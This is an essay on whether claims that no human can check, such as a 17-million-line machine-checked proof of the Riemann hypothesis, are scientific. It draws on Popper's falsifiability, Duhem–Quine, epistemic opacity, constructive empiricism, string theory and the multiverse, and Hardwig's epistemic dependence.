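# Falsifiability of scientific claims that no human can check, and verification by machines

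## What do "testable" and "no human can check" mean?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines of computer code. Software checked it within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but no person could go through every step by hand.

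The claim that the code proves the hypothesis is humanly uncheckable, meaning that no person or feasible group of people could test it without relying on a machine's result. Other such claims come from computer simulations and very large bodies of data. They are awkward for the philosophy of science, which has mostly assumed that the people who make a claim, or their colleagues, also test it. Whether a claim can be testable when nobody can test it depends on what "testable" means, and most discussions start from the answer that the philosopher Karl Popper gave in the 1930s.

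### Falsifiability

Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) proposes falsifiability as the criterion for separating the statements of empirical science from metaphysics. A theory is falsifiable if at least one possible basic statement contradicts it. A basic statement reports a particular observable event and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, has the form "There is an X at Y". In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), Popper contradicts the theory that all swans are white with the statement that a black swan stood by the statue of Empress Elizabeth in Vienna's Volksgarten on the morning of 16 May 1934. He admits that no such swan stood there, but the theory is still falsifiable because falsifiability depends only on the logical contradiction between the two statements.

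A theory is falsifiable if it divides all possible basic statements into two non-empty classes: those it contradicts, which are its potential falsifiers, and those it does not. Anyone who asserts the theory asserts that every potential falsifier is false. The theory implies nothing about the statements in the other class, many of which will also be false.

"Falsifiable" is therefore a different property from "tested", "falsified" and "true". Einstein's principle that inertial and gravitational mass are proportional is falsifiable, and it has survived experimental tests by Eötvös and later by Dicke. Bohr's 1913 model of the atom turned out to be false, but it is still falsifiable because its logical relation to possible observations has not changed. The theory that all human action is selfish may be true, but it is unfalsifiable because its defender can find a hidden selfish motive behind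 any act of kindness.

To falsify a theory, scientists have to accept a basic statement that contradicts it. Popper thought they should do so only for a reproducible effect that other people can test, not for a few stray observations. Accepting a report of a family of white ravens in the New York zoo would be enough to falsify "all ravens are black". If the ravens die before a visitor arrives, he can still question witnesses and look at documents. At some point the scientists stop testing and decide whether to accept the report. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules, rests on evidence and can be overturned by a later court.

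Popper's criterion requires only that it be logically possible for a falsifying event to occur and be open to observation. It does not require that anybody be able to carry out the falsification, as Popper pointed out to critics who had misread him. A claim can therefore be falsifiable even if no human can test it. Whether falsifiability is the right mark of science is a separate question (*Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (Norton, 2025) argues that it is the wrong one altogether), and the logical relation between a claim and the event that would falsify it exists either way.

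### What one case can settle

A single counterexample refutes a universal claim such as "all swans are white", but no number of favourable cases proves it. The reverse holds for claims of existence. One white raven proves "there are white ravens", but no failed search refutes it, because nobody can search all of space and time. Popper called both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable". He also saw that the logic itself is symmetrical, because denying a universal claim amounts to asserting an existential one. The law of conservation of energy, for example, can be restated as "there is no perpetual motion machine". The asymmetry comes from testing statements against single observed events.

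An existence claim becomes more testable when a theory narrows the search. Chemists looked for element 72 without success until Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. They then found it and named it hafnium. Norton gives the opposite example, an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen. Strictly, no search could rule it out, but atomic physics and quantum theory did so in practice by establishing which elements are possible.

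Popper applied his falsifiability criterion to empirical science and excluded mathematics. The logic carries over well enough if a computation can take the place of an observation. A claim is then falsifiable if some possible observation or finite computation would contradict it. Mathematics clearly shows how much a claim's falsifiability depends on its form.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. Any given even number can be checked in finitely many steps, by subtracting each smaller prime and seeing whether a prime is left. Subtracting 2 and 3 from 28 leaves 26 and 25, which are not prime, but subtracting 5 leaves 23, which is prime, so 28 passes. A single even number that fails would refute the conjecture, but the numbers that pass don't prove that the untested ones will.

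By contrast, no amount of checking cases, by people or machines, can prove or refute the similar-looking twin prime conjecture. It says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. This means that for every number N, there is a pair beyond N. Finding another pair does not prove the conjecture, since that pair might be the last. Searching a long stretch of numbers and finding none does not refute it either, since the next pair may lie further on. The claim that there is an odd perfect number is different again, because one example would prove it but no unsuccessful search could refute it. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.)

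Mathematicians get around these limits with proofs. A proof is a finite text, so the claim that every line follows by the rules from the lines before it covers a finite list. One bad line refutes that claim, and checking every line establishes it. A bad line invalidates only the proof; the theorem may still be true. A proof of the twin prime conjecture, if someone found one, would replace a claim about infinitely many numbers, which nobody can check case by case, with a claim about finitely many lines, perhaps 17 million, which a person or a machine could check.

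### Which assumption failed?

A refutation in physics is never as conclusive as a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be. A theory on its own implies nothing about what will happen in a particular laboratory. To get a prediction, the physicist has to add initial conditions and auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions about instruments and circumstances. The French physicist Pierre Duhem and later the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine concluded that a failed prediction counts against the theory and its auxiliary hypotheses together, a view now called the Duhem–Quine thesis.

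The hunt for the ether is a good example. Nineteenth-century physicists held that light travels at a fixed speed through a motionless medium, the ether. Call that theory T, and add three auxiliary hypotheses:

- A1: the Earth moves through the ether.
- A2: the arms of the measuring apparatus keep their length when the apparatus turns.
- A3: the apparatus is sensitive enough to register the effect.

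From these it follows that light should take slightly different times along the two arms, and that turning the apparatus should shift the interference pattern. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley turned it in 1887 and did not find the expected shift. The inference they were entitled to is short:

*If T and A1 and A2 and A3, then a shift. No shift. So at least one of T, A1, A2 and A3 is false.*

Logic alone does not determine which assumption to give up. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz gave up A2 and proposed that bodies contract in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether. Popper used the contraction hypothesis as an example of a bad way to rescue a theory, because he believed it had no testable consequences of its own. After the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum corrected him, he conceded that it had some, though fewer than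 relativity. Popper's rule is sensible, though logic does not require it: scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable than before.

Delegating a check to a machine adds one more auxiliary hypothesis, that the machine worked. Suppose a program reports an even number greater than 2 that is not a sum of two primes. Either Goldbach's conjecture is false or the program has a bug. If the number is small, anybody can find out which on paper, by subtracting each smaller prime and checking whether the result is prime. Nobody can do this by hand for a forty-digit number, so the mathematician, like Michelson and Morley, can't tell from the result alone whether the main hypothesis or an auxiliary one is false.

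### Five obstacles

People fail to check falsifiable claims for at least five different reasons, and machines help with some of them much more than with others.

The obstacle to checking Alpöge's proof is its length. It fills 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). At one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a reader would need about 140 years. A team of 140 might finish in one year, but each member would have to trust the others for nearly all of it, and if they misjudged one line in ten thousand, they would misjudge 1,700 lines in total. A computer can remove this obstacle completely because it applies the same rule to every line.

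**Cost or time** can stop people from checking a claim even when there is nothing long to read. A person could do the arithmetic of a weather forecast by hand, but would finish long after the weather had passed. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) points out that a prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless. Faster machines can check more in the time available, but they still have limits. If the smallest counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture had more digits than the observable universe has atoms, no computer could ever write it out. The conjecture would then be false and falsifiable, but no search could refute it.

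**Physical access** is the problem when people cannot reach the evidence. String theory, a proposed fundamental theory of physics, differs from established theories only at energies so high that, according to Norton, decisive tests are not feasible and may never be. His other example is the cosmological principle, that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. Astronomers keep finding irregularities at the largest scales they can survey, but a defender can always appeal to a larger volume, eventually one that nobody can observe. If space is infinite, the principle is also hard to check for the same reason as the twin prime conjecture, because however much we survey, there is more beyond. More computing power does not solve the problem of access, but better detectors and probes can extend what we observe, as long as a signal can reach them.

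**Missing concepts** are harder to notice. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer follows every molecule in a glass of water and prints out all their movements. Someone with no concept of turbulence could not use the printout to check whether the water was turbulent, because he would not know what to look for. A milder and more common problem is that the concepts exist but hardly anyone has them. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked specialists in machine-checked proof to verify one of his results because, Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports, nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for it. Half a year later they had confirmed it. Once people have put definitions into a form a computer can process, it can check what follows from them, but it cannot in the same way give a person a concept they lack. If a machine found a pattern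 that nobody had a word for, its users would be unsure what it had found.

**Opacity** is the last obstacle, and it needs a definition of its own.

### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in a 2004 book and distinguished two kinds in 2009. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A statistics program is opaque in the first sense to a biologist who uses it without having read its code, but a few weeks of study might change that. Humphreys considers most processes in computational science essentially opaque, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.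 He uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the resulting problem of how people are to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

His best examples are agent-based models, in which a programmer writes rules for individuals and then runs the program to see how a whole population behaves. The run produces patterns that nobody wrote into the rules and that nobody could have obtained without it. Yet Thomas Schelling worked out the first such models of residential segregation by hand. The same kind of process became opaque only because there was much more of it.

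That makes the word "impossible" in the definition ambiguous. A person with unlimited time and paper could do every step of a simulation, and the philosopher Manfred Stöckler concluded that in principle a simulation contains nothing that people could not work out without computers. Humphreys calls that a fantasy. Real scientists do not have unlimited time, and he thinks an account of what they can know should start from what they can do. He is right about the scientists, but his reply makes essential opacity depend on human speed and lifespan, which leaves no clear boundary between a computation that is essentially opaque and one that is just long. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the Schelling case better than a sharp line does.

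A machine can rerun an opaque process, and a second program written by other people can recompute the result. It is useful to know that the two programs agree, but the user still knows no more about the steps. New mathematics can sometimes remove the opacity. If somebody finds an exact solution to equations that previously needed a simulation, people can follow the derivation instead.

Opacity is also harmless when the output can be checked on its own. Claude produced a proof, and a checker can go through a proof line by line without knowing how it was found. A simulation's forecast for the year 2100 can't be checked this way. Until 2100, the only evidence for the forecast is the process that produced it and that process's record on other questions.

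## Is a claim that people cannot test still scientific?

A climate forecast for the year 2100 is already falsifiable, and therefore scientific, before any person or machine takes the thermometer readings. The same reasoning seems to cover a claim that no person will ever test. Popper (1959) wrote in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that logic does not deal with whether anyone makes the effort to test a statement. On this argument, a claim that people cannot check can still be scientific, and the need for a machine to check it reflects only human limits.

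The conclusion is right, but the argument leaves out what Popper required of the people who do the testing.

### Testing by other people

Popper required that different people be able to test a basic statement by observation, which he called intersubjective testing. He took the idea from Kant, who thought a justification was objective if anybody could in principle test and understand it. Popper dropped the idea of justification but kept the requirement that other people be able to test a claim. He used the term "occult effect" for an effect that a physicist gets in his own laboratory but cannot tell others how to reproduce. No serious physicist would publish such an effect as a discovery.

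Other people also decide when the testing stops. Every basic statement implies further statements that somebody could test, so testing has no logical end. Scientists stop at statements that are easy to test and that they can agree on. In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller repeated Michelson and Morley's experiment, found a slight effect, and told the American Physical Society that he had refuted Einstein's theory. The members disagreed, since hundreds of other experiments had given contrary results and relativity was by then well established in physics. Crease, in *Finding the flaw in falsifiability*, counts the episode against Popper, but Popper himself noted that later tests were again negative and that physicists attributed Miller's result to unknown sources of error. That fits his rule that only a reproducible effect falsifies a theory.

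Sometimes only a machine can make the observation. A detector deep underground registers that a neutrino, a particle that passes through almost everything, has hit an atom in a tank of water. Physicists cannot look into the tank and check this in the way that a visitor to the park can check a report of a black swan. They can all see a line on a screen, so "the screen shows a signal" is a good basic statement. "A neutrino hit an atom" is a hypothesis that explains the signal, and it needs the auxiliary hypothesis that the detector was working.

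Popper answered most of this objection. He was willing to replace "observable event" with "event involving position and movement of macroscopic physical bodies", which covers a line on a screen. He also held that every basic statement is a hypothesis with further testable consequences. For example, a swan reported as black may be a white one covered in soot. The neutrino report is also a hypothesis, though it takes more physics to connect it to what people see.

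Popper also gave human eyesight no special authority. Seeing a pointer move may cause a scientist to accept the statement "the pointer moved", but in his view it does not justify the statement, any more than thumping the table would. He even thought it might be necessary to measure the reaction times of the experts who carry out a test, much as one calibrates an instrument. If a person's experience cannot justify a statement, a machine's report is no less justified because the machine has no experience.

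Most empiricists think Popper went too far here. They hold that perceptual experience gives a reason to accept a basic statement, though it does not guarantee that the statement is true. According to *Karl Popper's Theory of the Empirical Basis*, critics have long attacked his alternative, that scientists accept basic statements by a "free decision". If the critics are right, someone who watches the pointer has a reason to accept the statement that someone who only reads the log lacks, and the person reading the log needs separate evidence that it is reliable. This affects how strongly the evidence supports the claim but does not make the claim unscientific.

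Agreement among testers still matters. Popper warned that if scientists could no longer agree on basic statements, the result would be a new "Babel of Tongues" and science would collapse. Physicists can check a neutrino detector by building a second one that works on a different principle and comparing the results. If only one machine gives a result, and its owner won't explain how to build another, the result is close to what Popper called an "occult effect".

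### Observable by whom?

Astronomers have relied on telescopes since 1610, when Galileo reported moons around Jupiter that he had seen through one. His report depended on the auxiliary hypothesis that the telescope worked. But a doubter could point the telescope at a distant tower, read the inscription, and then walk over and compare. People could therefore test the telescope on things they could also see with the naked eye before they trusted it on things they could not. They still had to assume that lenses bend light from the sky in the same way as light from a tower.

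Programs offer the same kind of overlap, since a mathematician can compare a program's answers for small even numbers with her own. Going beyond the overlap is riskier than it was for Galileo, though, because programs can fail abruptly. A program that stores whole numbers in 64 binary digits may be right about every number a person would care to check, yet go wrong above about 18 quintillion. The comparison with telescopes is fair, but each machine still needs its own evidence that it works beyond the range people can check.

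In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended constructive empiricism, which distinguishes what people could observe without instruments from what they could not. According to his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, and a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if what it implies about observable things is true. Jupiter's moons count as observable because an astronaut who got close enough would see them with the naked eye, but bacteria do not, because nobody can see one without a microscope at any distance. A constructive empiricist can therefore use bacteriology without believing that bacteria exist.

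This assumes, as *Constructive Empiricism and Anti Realism* (1988) spells out, that people can get evidence about whether a theory is correct only from its claims about observables. "Observable" therefore has to mean observable by human beings. *The Deep Black Sea* (2005) compares the word to "portable". Whether a piano is portable depends on human strength as well as on the piano, and whether a thing is observable likewise depends on human eyesight.

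Grover Maxwell had already argued against drawing a line between the observable and the unobservable in 1962. In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities*, he imagined a scientist called Jones who explains disease by tiny organisms, "crobes", before anyone has thought of a microscope. Philosophers tell Jones that crobes are unobservable in principle, since his own theory makes them too small to see, but then someone builds a microscope that reveals them. Maxwell also described a series of ways of seeing, from looking through a window to using spectacles, binoculars, and weak and strong microscopes, with no obvious point where observation ends. He added that people might one day have eyes like electron microscopes, and concluded that nothing is unobservable in principle.

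Nixon (2004) sides with van Fraassen against both arguments, and seems right to do so. The line between observable and unobservable can be vague and still exist, just as some men are bald and others are not, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Van Fraassen answered the argument about electron-microscope eyes by saying that he would not call his copper mortar and pestle breakable just because a giant could break it. He can also move the line a little without giving up his view. Gava (2018), in *How to Save van Fraassen's Own Antirealism*, notes that van Fraassen never thought his view depended on exactly where the line fell, and Votsis (2025), in *Grounded Empiricism*, describes how van Fraassen later admitted that the class of observables may be larger than he had first imagined.

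Scientific realists, who think that a theory's success is a reason to believe in the unseen things it posits, often reply that instruments have made unobservable things observable. Feser (2026) notes that van Fraassen challenges this reply in a later book, *Scientific Representation*, by suggesting that a microscope may produce new images rather than let us see small things. Rain and sunlight similarly produce a rainbow, which everyone can see and photograph although there is no arch in the sky.

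Ian Hacking gave a good answer to this suspicion in the early 1980s. He described a grid that tests the microscope as the tower tested the telescope. Technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and make it in metal. The same grid and letters then appear under microscopes that work on quite different physical principles. Anyone who thinks the image is an artefact has to suppose that the technicians failed to make the grid and that several unrelated processes all happen to show it anyway.

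Paul Churchland asked why size should affect whether something counts as observable when distance does not. A woman on Earth needs technology to see either a small moon of Jupiter or a bacterium: she must travel to see the moon and use a lens to see the bacterium. Churchland also imagined humanoids whose left eye works like an electron microscope, and asked whether they would be entitled to believe in viruses when we were not. Van Fraassen replied that we would at first treat the humanoids as we treat instruments, as reliable indicators of whatever our science says they indicate. Viruses would become observable only if we admitted the humanoids to our epistemic community, the group whose limits determine what counts as observable. A machine that carries out experiments is in the same position as the humanoids.

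Even if van Fraassen is right, claims that no human can check can be scientific. His doctrine limits what a scientist has to believe, and he still counts bacteriology and particle physics as sciences. A very long proof is also observable by his standard, since each of Alpöge's 17 million lines is large enough to read. Nobody has to read the whole proof for it to count as observable, just as van Fraassen does not require the astronaut to make the trip.

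### Out of reach for every tester

People cannot see neutrinos, but detectors can register them. Some claims in physics may be impossible to test even with a detector, and writers on testability often conflate the two cases.

People may be able to test string theory in principle. The test may need energies around a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator, but a civilisation that reached those energies could carry it out.

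The multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of very many, is harder to test because in most versions no signal from the others can ever reach us. An observer in another universe couldn't see ours either, so no observer anywhere could see more than one. A few versions are easier to test. If another universe had collided with ours early on, it might have left a round mark in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that remains from the early universe. Stephen Feeney and colleagues searched satellite data for such marks in 2011 and found no convincing ones.

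In 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk complained in *Nature* that some physicists wanted to exempt string theory and the multiverse from experimental testing. They proposed asking the defender of any theory what possible observation would persuade them to give it up. If the answer is none, they said, the theory is not scientific. Critics of string theory suspect that its defenders would never give it up. The theory needs ten dimensions of spacetime, and people experience four. According to Norton, the critics count this as an early refutation, while string theorists answer that the other six dimensions are rolled up too tightly to notice.

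The physicist Sean Carroll, who had called falsifiability an idea ready for retirement that same year, defended the multiverse. He thinks a good theory should say something definite about the world and help account for what we observe, but that we don't have to be able to observe everything it implies. He argues that physicists arrived at the multiverse because some theories of the early universe imply it, and that they can test those theories in other ways.

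His best example is a calculation Steven Weinberg made in 1987. If the energy of empty space varies from one universe to another, observers can exist only where it is small enough for galaxies to form, because a larger value makes matter fly apart first. Observers should therefore expect to find a small value, but probably not one far smaller than galaxies require. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which fits a small positive value.

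So universes that nobody can observe may affect what people here should expect to observe. But Weinberg's reasoning needs a rule for how common each kind of universe is, and cosmologists have not agreed on one. A physicist who chooses the rule after seeing the data can make the calculation fit a wide range of values. Until cosmologists fix the rule in advance, the calculation gives the multiverse only weak support.

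Norton takes a sensible view of claims about universes that never affect ours. He does not regard them as responsible empirical science, but he thinks it uncharitable to class them with fantasies about aliens who built the pyramids, and he suggests that they may be speculations worth keeping in case they become useful. A more powerful accelerator could produce evidence about string theory, but no machine could test these claims, because no signal from such a universe would reach its instruments.

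### The no-alternatives argument

The philosopher Richard Dawid, in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), defended string theorists' confidence by arguing that a theory can gain support before anyone tests its predictions. Physicists have searched hard for another theory that unifies gravity with the other forces, and in his view they have found no serious rival. String theory has also explained things that nobody designed it to explain, such as the entropy of certain black holes. Earlier theories with similar support have done well when tested. Physicists relied on the Higgs boson for decades, largely because they had no good alternative, and experimenters found it in 2012.

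In 2015 Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger turned the claim about missing rivals into a theorem. Let *T* be the statement that the theory is empirically adequate, so that it agrees with all observations in its field, including future ones. Let *F* be the statement that scientists have looked hard for alternatives and found none. Between them is a number that nobody knows, the number of satisfactory alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Dawid and his co-authors assume that:

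- the more alternatives there are, the less likely it is that the theory in hand is the right one;
- the more alternatives there are, the less likely it is that a search finds none;
- *F* bears on *T* only through the number of alternatives;
- the difficulty of the problem, which also affects whether a search succeeds, is independent of that number.

If scientists are also unsure how many alternatives there are, then *P(T | F) > P(T)*. The failed search makes it more probable that there are few alternatives, and so more probable that the theory is right.

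A simple example shows how much this can amount to. A physicist gives a probability of 0.2 to there being few alternatives and 0.8 to there being many. With few, the theory has a 0.5 chance of being right, and with many, 0.05. Before the search,

*P(T) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.*

Suppose that a search would find nothing with probability 0.8 if there were few alternatives and 0.4 if there were many. After it finds nothing, the probability of few alternatives is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or one third, and

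*P(T | F) = 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.20.*

The theory has gained six percentage points without an experiment. But the gain almost disappears if the problem is so hard that a search would probably find nothing however many alternatives exist. If the probability of finding nothing is 0.99 with few alternatives and 0.95 with many, the same calculation gives only 0.143. The theorem guarantees that the probability rises, but the rise may be too small to matter. Unifying gravity with the other forces is very hard, so the lack of rivals to string theory may show little more than the difficulty of the problem.

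Dawid accepts that the argument needs support and looks for it in the track record of similar theories, which is mixed. In 1880 hardly any physicist had an alternative to the ether, and twenty-five years later Einstein did without it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has collected cases in which scientists failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Ellis and Silk point to elegant theories that observation ruled out, including the steady-state theory of the universe and an early scheme for unifying the forces of particle physics. Someone certain that infinitely many alternatives exist can also reject the argument at the start, because they would learn nothing from a failed search.

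The physicist Carlo Rovelli objects to the word "confirmation". Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, count any increase in a theory's probability as confirmation, even one from 14 to 14.3 per cent, but most people think of a confirmed theory as one they can rely on. Rovelli allows that the considerations Dawid lists help physicists decide what to work on, and that seems the right use for them. The theorem is valid, but nobody has a large enough sample of comparable theories to say how much it should raise anyone's confidence.

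### False claims that no algorithm can catch

If physics can put some claims beyond every tester, perhaps logic can too. In *Undecidable Falsification*, Li tries to prove that it can, using the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, so the difficulty is with programs that run forever.

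Li assumes that recognising a counterexample is something a computer could do, and calls a proposition practically falsifiable if some algorithm stops and reports "falsified" when the proposition is false. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Build a device that runs a given program and emits a photon if the program stops.
2. Consider the proposition "The device will eventually emit a photon". It is false exactly when the program runs for ever.
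3. Suppose that one procedure could falsify every false proposition of this kind. It would then identify every program that runs for ever.
4. Running the programs identifies all those that stop. The two methods together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Li concludes that some false empirical propositions are falsifiable in principle but algorithmically undecidable.

The mathematics behind step 4 is standard, but the example does not support the conclusion. "The device will eventually emit a photon" is an existence claim with no time limit. Like "there are white ravens", it has no potential falsifier, since a device that is dark at noon may flash at one o'clock. Li's proposition was never falsifiable in principle, so undecidability did not make it unfalsifiable.

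Small changes to the proposition remove the problem. "The device will never emit a photon" is a universal claim, and a single photon refutes it. "The device will emit a photon within a year" can be settled by watching the device for a year. More generally, some claims state that every number passes a test that a program can complete in finite time. If such a claim is false, a program that checks the numbers in order will eventually find a counterexample. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. Undecidability therefore cannot prevent a false claim of this kind from being refuted, although the search may take longer than the universe lasts.

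The word "undecidable" can also mislead, because it applies to an infinite family of questions, not to a single one. For any single device that will stay dark forever, a program that only prints "falsified" gives the right answer. Nobody would have a reason to trust that program, but it meets Li's definition. Turing's theorem implies that any fixed method that never reports "falsified" wrongly will miss some of the devices that stay dark, though a different method may catch those.

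There is still a parallel between computing and experiment. *Computational Epistemology* compares the halting problem with the problem of induction. Someone testing a law of nature never has all the data, while someone facing the halting problem has the whole program from the start but may never see everything it does.

Li grants that scientists run out of time long before the halting problem would stop them, but considers this less fundamental because it is a limit of resources. For claims that people cannot check, the limit on time matters more than the halting problem. *Tractable Falsifiability* (Gradwohl and Shmaya, 2013) proposes strengthening Popper's criterion to account for such limits. It requires that when an observation is inconsistent with a theory, there is a short proof of the inconsistency. It also gives examples of economic theories that are falsifiable in Popper's sense but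 fail this requirement.

A hypothetical theory holds that every firm in an industry belongs to one of three types, and that two firms of the same type never trade with each other. An economist has a complete list of who trades with whom among a thousand firms. If the theory fits the data, she can show it by labelling each firm with a type, and a colleague can check the labels in an afternoon. If the theory doesn't fit, no labelling works, but she may have no quick way to show that, because there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings to rule out. The data would then contradict the theory, but possibly nobody could demonstrate it. A computer may do better than trying every labelling, but computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case.

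### If there is no criterion

All these arguments rest on the assumption that it is worth asking whether a claim is scientific. In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that it is not. He thought that no criterion had ever separated the sciences from everything else, and that falsifiability did especially badly because it counts even a crank's claims as scientific if they are definite enough to be false. The year before, a federal judge had struck down an Arkansas law on the teaching of creation science, partly on the ground that creation science was not testable. Laudan agreed that schools should not teach it as science but thought the judge's reasoning was wrong, because creationists make testable claims about the age of the Earth, and those claims have failed the tests.

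Norton gives more examples. A nineteenth-century map of the flat Earth, centered on the North Pole, puts the southern tips of Africa and South America much further apart than sailors find them to be, so the theory is falsifiable and wrong. Dowsers claim to detect underground water, and in 1986 the German government paid for a test of 500 of them, so dowsing is falsifiable too. By contrast, for most of atomic theory's history, atoms were too small for anyone to detect. Norton calls the theory unfalsifiable for that period, using the word in a more practical sense than Popper did. Even so, he is right that it would have been a bad mistake to reject atoms along with the spirits of séances.

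Norton also repeats an objection that goes back to the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All electrons have spin one half" is falsifiable, but its denial, "some electron does not have spin one half", is not. It would be strange if a physicist stopped doing science whenever she wondered whether the law was false. Norton concludes that a claim is good science because of the strength of the evidence for it, which comes in degrees.

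Scientific American's *The Idea That a Scientific Theory Can Be ‘Falsified’ Is a Myth* goes further, arguing that falsification cannot work even in principle. Its example is a fossil rabbit in Precambrian rock, which would supposedly refute the theory of evolution. To date the fossil, scientists would need physics, chemistry and geology, any of which might be at fault. This is the Duhem–Quine thesis again, and it is a good reason not to abandon a theory over one result, but scientists can still test the dating methods separately and find out which assumption failed.

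Laudan and Norton are right that being testable does not by itself support a claim. Norton still treats untestability as a warning sign. When nothing could count against a proposal, either it has no contact with experience, as with a universe that never affects ours, or its defenders keep finding excuses, as when an early champion of dowsing explained that dowsers were clairvoyant. Both are faults in the evidence, and asking what could falsify a proposal is a quick way to find them.

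Testability also helps determine how strong the evidence is. Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. Suppose a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and a checker, human or computer, passes every true claim. If the checker also passes one false claim in a hundred, a pass raises the claim's probability to about 92 per cent. If it passes half of all false claims, a pass raises the probability to only 18 per cent, and if it passes everything, the probability stays at 10 per cent.

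## How much of science already rests on results that no one person has checked?

Decades before AI systems wrote proofs, physicists published results that none of them had checked from start to finish. In 1983 *Physical Review Letters* printed a short paper with 99 authors on how often high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. The philosopher John Hardwig used the paper in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) to argue that much of science does not fit the usual picture of knowledge, in which whoever knows something also has the evidence for it.

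William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig how the team had worked. They spent about 50 person-years on equipment and improvements to the accelerator, and perhaps 50 more on collecting data. Then they split into five groups, looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and used computers to pick out 47 charmed ones. One group needed about 60 person-years to analyse a third of the data. If the others worked at the same pace, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years, twice as long as it would take to read Alpöge's proof at a line a minute. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

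### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig starts with a layperson, B, who believes a claim *p* because an expert, A, believes it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A has evidence for *p* from a long inquiry. B has not carried out the inquiry, perhaps never could, and may not even understand the evidence.
2. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*.
3. B's belief is then rational. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, because nobody can collect the evidence for everything.
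4. Scientists are in B's position towards one another. They rarely repeat each other's experiments, and most of their footnotes are appeals to authority.
5. So either a person can know something on other people's evidence, or nobody individually knows much of what science has discovered.

Hardwig illustrates step 5 with a chain of five people. With jobs from a particle experiment filled in, it might look like this:

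- A, an engineer, knows how sharp the camera's pictures are.
- B, a technician, knows the energy of the beam.
- C knows that A knows about the camera, and works out that the tracks in the pictures are real decays.
- D relies on B for the energy and on C for the decays, and calculates how often charmed particles appear.
- E reads D's result.

If this is the only way to reach the result, nobody in the chain has all the evidence for it. Hardwig grants that a bold philosopher could deny that anyone knows the result, but that would mean denying that most cooperative research produces knowledge. His alternatives are that D and E know the result "vicariously", without having the evidence, or that the five know it as a group, so that D can say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig thinks readers may find the group option easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand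 a claim and have the evidence for it.

The group option works fairly well for the charm paper, whose authors together had most of the evidence, but badly for a claim that no human can check. No group of people has gone through Alpöge's proof, so the group would have to include the computer, and it is hard to see in what sense a computer understands the theorem. Vicarious knowledge extends to this case more easily, since E already relies on evidence that E has never seen. Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) defends a view of this kind, in which trust in another person can ground knowledge.

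A weaker part of Hardwig's argument is his claim that B's reasons are not evidence for *p*. He points out that the case for *p* is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before. That is true for A and anyone else who already has the evidence. But B has learned something that is more likely if *p* is true than if it is false, which is what most people mean by evidence.

### Choosing between experts

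Hardwig concluded that a layperson should usually defer to experts, unless there are signs that the experts are biased or lying. In a second paper (1991), he called this trust "at least partially blind". In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman replied that it need not be blind. A layperson who lacks an expert's reasons can have other grounds for thinking those reasons are good, and may even be able to choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five sources of evidence for this choice: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" who judge the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

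A layperson usually can't judge the arguments directly, because they depend on technical premises. But she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, but a weak one, since a well-coached witness can also seem quick and well informed.

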